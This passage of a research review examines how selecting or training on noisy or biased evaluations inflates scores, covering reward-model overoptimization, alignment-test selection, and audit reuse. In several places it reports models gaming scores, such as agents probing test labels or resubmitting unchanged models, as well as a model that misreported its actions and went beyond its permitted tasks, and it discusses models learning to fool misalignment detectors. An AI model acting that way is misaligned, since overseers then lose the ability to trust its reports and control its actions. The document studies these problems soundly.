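Their positive result needs more assumptions. If error and true performance are independent and both light-tailed, and true performance has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true performance without limit. They prove similar results for a selector that keeps every candidate above a threshold, again assuming independence. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true performance, the selected candidates' average true performance returns to the population average as the threshold rises. If the error's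 tail falls faster than every exponential, this average grows without limit.

### Overoptimizing a reward model

The best-known measurements of this effect are from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a language model can be optimized for a learned reward before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's preferences.

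In the best-of-n experiments, a language model wrote n answers to each prompt, the proxy picked the one it scored highest, and Gao and colleagues recorded the gold score of that answer. They measured selection pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The average gain in gold score followed the curve

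gold score = d (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly with n, the decline takes a very large search. If the peak were at 100 answers, half of the gain would be gone at about 100,000 answers and all of it at about 5 million.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d). Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

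One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge." With 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for individual prompts were erratic, however, and with 30,000 answers the proxy picked an answer about a pothole that had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

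Independent normal errors, which cause the shrinkage described earlier, can't produce such a decline, because the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which selection reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

Later work mainly revised the explanation for this finding. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found mostly light-tailed rewards. Their theorems imply that independent, light-tailed errors wouldn't make true performance fall, so they suspect that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. They also mention other explanations, such as heavier tails in the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

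The experiments selected single answers, but a selection loop chooses a version of a system by its average score over many tasks. Averaging reduces the effect of isolated grading errors, but not the effect of a habit that the grader overrates on every task. The gold standard was another reward model, so the results don't cover differences between that model and what people want.

### Why pursuing a proxy first helps and then hurts

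Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation of Goodhart effects that doesn't rely on noise or heavy tails. They describe a system's behavior by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all achievable behaviors form a shape with flat sides. A reward assigns a value to each action in each situation, so the total reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates and increases fastest in one fixed direction.

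The true reward and the proxy reward each have such a direction. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But eventually the system reaches a side of the shape. It can then raise the proxy further only by moving along that side, which may lower the true reward.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let x be a system's correctness and y the length of its answers. The true reward is x − y/2, but the proxy is x + y, which rewards length. The system is limited to 2x + y ≤ 3. Starting from (0, 0), it improves the proxy fastest by raising x and y equally until it reaches (1, 1), where the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 0.5. From there, it can raise the proxy only by trading correctness for length. It ends at (0, 3), where the proxy is 3 and the true reward is −1.5.

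Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments such as grids and random decision problems. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Declines were more likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was larger and when optimization was stronger.

They also derive a stopping rule. If the developer knows an upper limit on the angle, which measures how wrong the proxy is, they can stop optimizing as soon as some true reward within that angle might start to fall. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In most cases the true reward would have kept rising if optimization had continued. The rule gives no protection if the developer underestimates the angle.

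### Whether a checker stays valid as candidates improve

Developers can test a grader before using it, but only on the candidates they have at the time. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, by Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), examines what happens to such a test when the candidates improve.

Some tasks have two requirements, F and M, but a checker for F alone. For example, an answer to a GSM8K word problem may need both the right format (F) and the right number (M). A developer might test the format checker by measuring how well its ratings of new answers predict overall success. The usual statistic is the AUC, the probability that the checker rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with half credit for ties.

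A perfect format checker always rates a success above an answer with the wrong format. But it can't distinguish a success from an answer with the right format and the wrong number, so it gets half credit for those pairs. If q is the share of failures that have the right format, its AUC is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 1/2 = 1 − q/2

As the language model learns the format, q rises and the learned format checker's AUC falls, although the checker hasn't changed. In the GSM8K experiment, training raised the success rate from 30% to 65% and q from 0.16 to 0.96. The checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to chance, yet the checker still rated successes above wrongly formatted answers more than 99% of the time.

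The same statistic can also rank a worse checker above a better one. In an engine-design task, a perfect checker of feasibility had an AUC of 0.515 on the improved candidates. An imperfect checker scored 0.532 because its ratings contained a little information about the other requirement. Cieślak and Łubiński calculate that the order reverses once q exceeds 0.64, and in this test q was 0.97.

Retraining a checker because of a low AUC can therefore damage it. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs that process heart recordings, using checkers for whether a program stays within a device's time and memory limits. The original checkers had a perfect AUC. Retraining them on the newest candidates, labeled by overall success, lowered their AUC on older candidates to between 0.52 and 0.91. When the retrained checkers were used to help choose among 16 programs, the chosen program broke the limits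 1 to 6 percentage points more often. Labeling the new candidates by whether they met the limits helped but wasn't always enough, because few of them still broke the limits. Adding an equal number of older candidates to the correctly labeled new ones prevented the damage.

A low AUC can also mean the checker has really failed. In the engine task, an unrestricted search found designs that the checker rated 99.99% likely to be feasible, but only 1.8% of them were. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs fresh examples of the failure the checker should catch, and these become rare as candidates improve. Finding 100 wrongly formatted answers requires checking about 120 failures when q is 0.16, but 2,500 when q is 0.96. These experiments used small checkers and included only one study of retraining, so they don't show how often the problem affects large language model graders.

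### Tasks that the audit leaves out

An audit can be biased even if it grades every task perfectly, because it may cover only some of what deployment requires. Suppose the audit covers the kinds of task that make up 60% of deployment work. A change that improves those tasks by 3 points and worsens the other 40% by 6 points shows a 3-point gain on the audit. Its true effect is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6, a loss of 0.6 points. Adding more items of the kinds already covered would only measure the 3-point gain more precisely.

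In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the relevant tasks, and a developer, who trains a model to score well. They prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society if it omits some relevant tasks, even without sampling noise or leaked questions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) had already shown that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a proxy that ignores some relevant features can do unlimited harm.

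Truong and colleagues propose drawing the tasks at random and keeping them secret until the developer has finished. A developer who can't predict the tasks has a reason to improve on everything that might appear, including tasks the evaluator doesn't know about. Their guarantee depends on how well the developer's expectations match what society needs, and it weakens as repeated evaluations reveal which tasks the evaluator uses. The evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of tasks to restore it. Because the remedy relies on the developer's expectations, it offers less protection in a loop whose proposer only reacts to past scores.

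A deployed system may also change the people who use it, which tests on fixed data can't capture. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose preferences drift toward what they have already seen. The measure correctly represents the user's original preferences but underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate that scored highest on the measure had a goal value of only 986, while the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this only as an illustration of the risk, because the simulated user and algorithms are very simple.

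### How much selection is safe

One objection is that the most alarming theorems assume heavy-tailed errors or a particular kind of dependence, and real audits may have neither. Sampling noise in an accuracy score is light-tailed, and the score can't exceed 100%, so its error is bounded. The theorems also describe the limit of infinitely strong selection, but many loops test fewer than a hundred candidates. Keeping the top 10% worked as well with power-law errors as with normally distributed ones. Even where true performance eventually falls, a loop that stops early keeps most of the benefit.

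Kwa and colleagues provide some direct evidence for light tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a language model with the larger of the two. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one raised the reward from an average of 0.33 to 2.24, but the language model was very unlikely to write it. Making the model produce it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

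This is encouraging for reward models, though Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward, not of its error. They think a light-tailed reward could have a heavy-tailed error, but that this would be unusual. Their search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on quality, which they suspect was the case in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

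A flaw in a grader may be harder to detect than a gradually thickening tail, because it does not affect scores until a candidate exploits it. Whether a search stays in the safe range then depends on how often candidates exploit the flaw. If 1 candidate in 1,000 does, a loop that tests 80 candidates, as in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, has an 8% chance of including at least one that does. If the rate is 1 in 100, the chance is 55%. To rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence, a developer would have to inspect about 300 candidates and find no exploit.

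These probabilities assume a constant rate, but the rate may rise if the proposer imitates candidates that scored well. Greedy acceptance also makes an exploit persist, because later candidates start from the version that contains it. If the exploit adds 10 points to the score, a candidate that removes it without improving anything else will score 10 points lower, and the loop will reject it.

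## The case for selecting with an alignment test instead of training on it

A flawed test may do less damage if developers use it only to reject finished models. This view comes from AI safety, where the test looks for misalignment, a tendency to pursue aims the developers did not intend. Developers could train a model until it passes, or they could keep the test out of training, discard any model that fails, and start again with another training method. Supporters of the second approach say it differs in kind from the first. They are responding to the more pessimistic view that a company that detects misalignment must either stop development or train against the detector, which could teach the model to hide the problem.

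### Rejecting models and training them to pass

Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, and 10% of them produce aligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. But a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails the test would let it pass while still misaligned.

If the developer picks ideas at random and rejects every model that fails, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a passing model is aligned:

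odds after passing = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass the test. A passing model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer trains between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the penalty, and the smallest change that does so is often one that only fools the test. Nearly every model then passes, whether aligned or not, so the chance of alignment stays near 10%. Unlike the 50% figure, which follows from the assumptions, this estimate is a judgment about how training would respond to the penalty.

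The same difference appears in everyday tests. If a tester asks strangers to translate a sentence into French, most of those who succeed will be French speakers. If the tester announces the sentence in advance and offers a prize, people who speak no French will look up the translation.

Selection can't make up for a weak test or a poor list of ideas. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that an idea works after its model passes are 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. More tests of the same quality would help if their errors were independent. Passing seven such tests would raise the odds to 128 to 99, a probability of 56%. But if all seven miss the same misaligned models, passing all of them is little more evidence of alignment than passing one.

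### When ideas fail together

The calculation assumes that each idea has an independent chance of working. In practice, the ideas on a list tend to come from the same research community and rest on similar assumptions. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will eventually get one either way, so the final model is aligned with probability 10%, the same as with no test.

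In this case, each failure before a pass makes the passing model less likely to be aligned. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. The chance falls to 10% for a model that passes after one failure, and to about 1% after two. Under the less extreme assumption that either 20% of ideas work or none do, with equal probability, the final model has a 35% chance of being aligned.

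Ideas may also share the test's blind spots. Suppose that each idea again has an independent 10% chance of working, but there is a 10% chance that the test misses every misaligned model these ideas produce and a 90% chance that it catches them all. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if it fails, we now know that the test can probably detect this kind of misalignment, so if the second model passes, it has a 99% chance of being aligned.

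A string of failures can therefore make the next pass either more or less convincing. To tell which, the developer has to find out why the earlier models failed.

### When failures guide the next attempt

Developers who find out why a model failed will use that knowledge when they train the next one. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a loop of this kind, in which developers audit a model at several points in training, using many methods in parallel. If they see a warning sign, they look for its cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. The changes are meant to fix the cause of the misalignment rather than hide its first symptoms.

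The feedback helps if it makes aligned models more common. If it raised their share from 10% to 30% without affecting the test, a passing model would be aligned with probability 79%. But the feedback may instead produce misaligned models that are better at passing. With the share of aligned models still at 10%, the results would be:

| Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average number of models until one passes |
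|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 20% | 33% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.1 |

In the last row, misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones, so selecting with the test is as uninformative as training on it. The difference between selection and training is one of degree, because selection becomes more like training as new models inherit whatever helped earlier ones pass, which is a form of adaptive reuse. This usually happens slowly, since a pass-or-fail verdict on a finished model gives the developer at most one bit of information, while training on the test adjusts every weight many times. The table also shows that the search for a passing model gets quicker as the test gets worse, so a rising pass rate is not reassuring by itself.

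If the ideas are independent and the test doesn't change, the first model to pass is aligned with probability 50%, however many models failed before it. Attempts that aren't really new can lower that probability. Suppose the test's errors are random on each run, and the developer gives every model ten chances to pass. A misaligned model then passes at least once with probability 65%, and an aligned one almost certainly does, so a model that passes has only a 15% chance of being aligned. Retraining one method with new random seeds until a version passes can have much the same effect. Keeping the highest scorer instead of the first model to pass also favors models whose scores are most inflated by error, which matters most if errors are heavy-tailed.

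Anthropic acknowledges that every round puts some selection pressure on the audits. It considers it plausible that developers with excellent versions of many different audits could repeat the loop thousands of times without seriously weakening them. With only two or three audits and bad luck, a handful of rounds could be enough to produce a misaligned model that passes. Both estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and they depend on how common misalignment is to begin with. Under the plan, researchers who know all the audits test them by deliberately trying to build a misaligned model that passes. Success would show that the audits are inadequate, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

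Companies sometimes reject a finished model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI canceled a release planned for October 2026 after internal tests. The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. Rejecting the model leaves those tests as informative as before. If OpenAI instead revised the model repeatedly until it passed them, a pass would be weaker evidence, unless the revisions fixed the cause of the failures.

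### Which tests to train on

Critics reply that selecting with a test is not always better than training on it, because training affects both terms in Bayes' rule. Training on a test usually makes passing it less informative, but it may also make aligned models more common. Suppose it lowers the ratio of aligned models' pass rate to misaligned models' pass rate from 9 to 3. If it also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, a passing model has a 67% chance of being aligned, up from 50%. If the share rises only to 20%, the chance falls to 43%.

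On this view, some tests are more useful in training and others are more useful held out. A test that a highly capable model could easily fake may still be useful early in training, when the model is too weak to fake it and its habits are still forming. Rewarding honest answers at that stage might have a lasting effect. Other tests would do harm as training targets. If a developer rewards a model for reporting few mistakes, training may favor models that conceal their mistakes over mostly aligned models that report them.

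A developer who rejects 82% of models must also pay for five or six training runs to get one that passes, and few companies would discard several runs that cost billions of dollars each. Training on the test reduces the number of failures. Another option is to apply the test to small, cheap runs and drop the ideas that work badly before the expensive run.

A compromise is to collect many tests, train on few or none of them, use others to choose between methods, and reserve the best for a final check. This helps only if the reserved tests catch misaligned models that the others miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that researchers may easily misjudge whether they do. Studies of a model's safety share methods and assumptions, and if AI agents produce them, the agents may also share weights and training data. An assessment that treats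 such results as independent can be badly wrong even if each result is correct.

### Automated researchers with unlimited attempts

In two studies, AI agents proposed training methods and used test scores to decide what to try next. The agents selected far more than a developer who rejects a few models, but they were not supposed to train on the tests.

The first is by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents had to train a strong language model using labels from a weaker one, a stand-in for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

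(student's result − weak teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − weak teacher's result)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23 on predicting which chat response people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents never received the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring version, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out individual labels by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Limiting submissions suppressed these tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds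 of hours of research.

Some shortcuts relied on patterns in the data. On a task that involved checking mathematical solutions, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so it could score well without using the weak teacher. Such shortcuts also scored well on test data from a different source, even though testing on such data would normally expose overfitting.

The researchers then applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. The highest-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker there. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the 0.5-point gain was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's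 predictions poorly, but also note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the data and models where the agents found them.

### Automated researchers with reserved tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a stricter design. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents proposed methods for training a small open model, with about 30 minutes of computing time per method. The agents saw one another's results and could build on them.

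Each problem had three types of safety test:

1. Three to five benchmarks, averaging around 200 examples each, produced the score that the agents tried to raise. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test examples.
2. A separate benchmark, which the agents did not know about, helped choose among the leading methods.
3. Petri, an auditing tool, provided the final test. One AI model invents situations that might provoke the bad behavior, and a judge model rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

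The agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the first set of benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities.

On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the separate benchmark. This is a fair test because Chen and colleagues did not use that benchmark to pick these ten methods. The methods they picked with the benchmark's help also beat the untrained models on almost all of the Petri audits, and their gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. So in this study, selecting among roughly 150 methods per problem still produced real improvements on tests that the agents had not optimized.

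Using several benchmarks was important because gains on one barely carried over to others. When agents worked on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data and targeted only one benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on another. In a larger experiment on harmful requests, three teams each optimized for a different benchmark, and each winner's average change on the benchmarks it had not optimized for was close to zero.

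Even with several benchmarks, a higher score was not always better. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking on two of the problems. These are the average Petri ratings, where lower is safer:

| Position in the agents' ranking | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
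| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. On deception, the top method was no better than the middle one, within a margin of error of about 0.6 points, and the lowest was worse than no training. Four methods per problem are too few to show whether the benefit stops at the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may provide no further useful information, that the small models may be near their limit, or that safety may keep improving too slowly to detect. But the results are a reason to treat the score as a threshold and not assume the highest scorer is the most aligned.

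A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Only these reruns ever succeeded. Just one reached the top three on its problem, and none became a reported method.

The check on general abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods therefore passed it, even though their scores for following instructions fell by 9.5 to 12 points on half of the problems.

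In another experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, they had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released version. The agents optimized the Petri score directly, so the 65% is the result of selection, and Petri was no longer an independent test.

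In its summary of the study, Anthropic warns that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for misalignment in real use. Some failures may be too rare or too new for a benchmark to exist. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The study used Claude models both to propose methods and to judge the audits, so the proposers and judges may share some errors.

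Bowkis and colleagues explain why such errors may be hard to correct. In most research, later experiments or real-world failures reveal earlier mistakes. A developer can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it misbehaves, so the evidence has to come from proxies. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that, under pressure to satisfy human reviewers, the errors that remain will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

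## How much audited gain survives on fresh tests

The views described so far imply different results on fresh tests. If noise only exaggerates the winner's score, the score should fall on new items, but the system should still be about as good as any the loop could have found. If the audit has also distorted the choice, the system should be worse than one chosen with a better audit. Several studies from 2026 measured one or both of these effects in real selection loops.

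### The same loop with small and large audits

Hu and Tang made the most careful measurements, fixing their hypotheses in writing before the first run. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts a question into one of 50 types by the kind of answer it calls for. In Banking77, it matches a bank customer's message to one of 77 purposes. In GSM8K, it solves math word problems.

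As in the earlier exploratory runs, each loop generated up to four rewrites of a one-sentence instruction in each of twenty rounds. It used greedy acceptance and a fixed audit of 16, 64 or 256 items. Hu and Tang ran each combination with eight random seeds, which also changed the audit items, and measured true accuracy on 600 fresh items. The model that wrote the rewrites saw failures from a separate pool of 256 items, so audit size affected only the selection of rewrites.

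The table gives the average true gain over the starting instruction and the average inflation of the final one, in points, both measured with the fresh items:

| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 64 | True gain, 256 | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 | Inflation, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
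| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The final audit score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 audit items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. When a stronger proposer, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote the rewrites for the 1.5B model on TREC, the true gains rose to between 26 and 33 points, but the audit score with 16 items was still 22 points too high.

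The fresh items came from the same datasets as the audit and were graded by the same rules, so audit bias cannot explain the gap, which leaves noise and reuse. With 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction, averaged over all settings, was 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten. More than half of the inflation in the last ten rounds was therefore already present in the first three, when the loop had scored at most twelve candidates. The rest built up as the loop kept scoring new candidates on the same items. The proposer never saw those items, so they could influence later rewrites only by determining which instruction survived.

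### Inflated scores and lost performance

On TREC, the small audit also led to worse instructions. The 1.5B model ended 10.5 points lower in true accuracy with 16 audit items than with 256, and the 7B model ended 6.4 points lower. The larger audit gave better results in seven of eight paired runs for the 1.5B model and all eight for the 7B model. Discounting the final score could not recover this lost accuracy. Twelve TREC questions appeared in both the fresh set and the pool that supplied the audits, but removing them hardly changed these differences.

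TREC had unusually large room for improvement. The 1.5B model answered only 10.5% of the fresh questions correctly with its starting instruction, and the 7B model 37.2%. A 141-word instruction that Hu and Tang wrote by hand, defining all 50 question types, raised the 7B model's accuracy by 17 points, nearly as much as the best loops did.

On GSM8K, a larger audit did not clearly help. The true gain was 1.6 points higher with 256 items than with 16 (standard error 2.2), and no audit size produced an average gain above 3.1 points. A more precise audit doesn't help if the proposer writes no good rewrites. The loops with 16 items therefore fit the mild view, since their scores were badly inflated but there is little evidence that they lost performance.

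The Banking77 runs tested the more pessimistic prediction that a loop would accept harmful changes and get steadily worse. Three exploratory runs with 16 items had lost 5.4 points on average, a loss that was not statistically significant. The eight new runs lost an average of 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four ended below their starting accuracy. Audit scores in these eight runs rose by 12.5 points on average, so none of the reported gain was real.

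The earlier calculation of a steady decline assumed new audit items in every round. With a fixed audit, the eight Banking77 runs accepted twelve changes in total, five of which lowered accuracy on the fresh items. When a loop accepts only one or two changes in twenty rounds, losses have little chance to accumulate.

### How a lucky incumbent blocks later candidates

In the null loop, the incumbent's lucky score kept out equally good candidates. A lucky score can also keep out better ones. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 70% but it scores 76% on the audit, and a new candidate's true accuracy is 73%. If the candidate's audit error is zero, it scores 73% and the loop rejects it. If it shares half of the incumbent's luck, perhaps because the two give the same answers to many items, it scores 76% and ties. It wins only if luck, shared or its own, raises its score by more than three points.

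Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. The incumbent's luck works like a hidden acceptance threshold, which also stops harmful candidates, including ones that a loop with new items might accept by chance.

The accepted changes fit this explanation. With 16 items, the audited gains of changes accepted in the first round were too high by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly what the noise model predicted. Later changes were compared with an incumbent already selected on the same items, and their audited gains were too high by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 the model would have predicted for new items. However, Hu and Tang made this comparison after the fact and did not isolate lock-in as the cause.

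It is less clear how many real improvements the mechanism blocks. In separate exploratory runs with 256 audit items, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on fresh items too. These are the shares of candidates that appeared better than the incumbent:

| Measure | First round | Rounds 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score on the reused audit | 61% | 1.7% |
| Higher score on fresh items | 50% | 16% |
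| At least 1.8 points higher on fresh items | 32% | 2.3% |

The loop appeared to miss most of the late improvements, nearly all of which were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the fresh test. Some may be real gains that lock-in prevented, but they could also be noise in the fresh scores.

Drawing new audit items each round would remove the barrier, and Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when it reused items, but its average true gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. Reuse apparently helped more than it hurt here because most proposals were bad and lock-in prevented the loop from accepting them. This is weak evidence, since the loops with new items also had fewer valid candidates per round, 2.3 compared with 3.1.

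### Starting from a good instruction

The large TREC gains came partly from the poor starting instruction. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from the same instruction and gained 37 to 39 points at every audit size, almost all of it in the first round. An improvement that large can be detected with even a tiny audit.

Hu and Tang then restarted the loop from an instruction that an earlier run had produced. On TREC, only 5% of rewrites improved accuracy, and the average rewrite lowered it by 14 points. On Banking77, 45% of rewrites improved accuracy, but only 5% improved it by more than 2 points. With 16 items, the average reported gain was 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while true accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points.

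With a 256-item audit, the reported gains were smaller, but the true gains rose to 4.6 points on TREC and 2.0 on Banking77. The increase in true gain is less certain than the reduction in overstatement. Hu and Tang planned four runs per audit size and added four more after seeing the results. Neither set of runs showed a significant difference in true gain on its own.

These runs are probably closer to how developers use selection on an established system, where the easy improvements are already in place and the remaining gains are small. Noise in the audit will still make some changes look like improvements.

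### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang also tested two widely used programs for improving prompts. GEPA has a language model examine failures on small batches of training tasks and rewrite the instruction. It keeps a pool of candidates and returns the one with the best audit score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions first, then searches among them for the one that scores best. In both tests, Qwen3.5-4B performed the task, a 27-billion-parameter model proposed the instructions, and each combination had five runs.

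The table compares the gains on the audit with the true gains, in points, and includes the restarted loops from above:

| Method and task | Audit gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 | Audit gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop from a good start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Simple loop from a good start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA from one sentence, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
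| GEPA from one sentence, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a good start, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a good start, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 audit items, GEPA overstated its gains by about 19 to 26 points, yet its true gains were not significantly lower than with 256 items. Scoring each candidate on fewer items let GEPA try more candidates. The runs that started from one sentence were limited to 2,250 graded answers, which allowed a pool of about nine candidates with 256 items and about 91 with 16. Each choice was much less reliable with 16 items, but the larger pool roughly made up for that. The extra search required about 107 calls to the proposing model instead of ten or fewer.

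MIPROv2 drew on practically the same set of proposed instructions with either audit, so the small audit reduced precision without adding candidates to compensate. On TREC, the larger audit raised the true gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points and did better in all five runs, though it required sixteen times as much evaluation. The 16-item audit also produced many ties. In three of the ten small-audit runs, six to nine instructions shared the top score, and MIPROv2 returned the first of them, which was the original instruction.

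Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the noise model predicted from the size of the final pool. Hu and Tang point out that the audit had already helped decide which candidates entered that pool. Reusing the audit therefore probably added to the overstatement from noise. Their results concern the scores GEPA uses for selection and don't contradict its developers' published gains, which were measured on separate tests.

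### A finance agent that seemed 14 points better

The loops above changed only instructions for short tasks. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, studied an agent that searches company filings and answers research questions. The agent searches differently on every run, so its score varies even when the agent is unchanged. On 18 development questions with 149 grading criteria, seven runs of the same agent met between 105 and 123 criteria, a range of 12 percentage points.

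An optimizer then read the records of the agent's work, changed one thing per round, and kept the change if the score rose by at least one point in a single run. The first change raised the number of criteria met from 109 to 116. The optimizer accepted it, although two of the identical runs had differed by the same amount, scoring 116 and 109. The second change added rules for interpreting ambiguous financial terms and brought the total to 130, an overall gain of 14 percentage points. On nine held-out questions, with three runs per version, the gain was 1.5 points (95% interval −5.3 to +7.2).

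The development runs already suggested that the gain was inflated. The original agent met an average of 115 criteria over its seven runs, so the starting score of 109 was low. The optimizer's next two attempts kept the new rules and each added another instruction, but met only 113 and 117 criteria. Those two runs and the earlier run that met 130 average 120, about 3 points above the original agent's average. The extra instructions may have done some harm, but run-to-run noise is a likely cause of much of the false gain.

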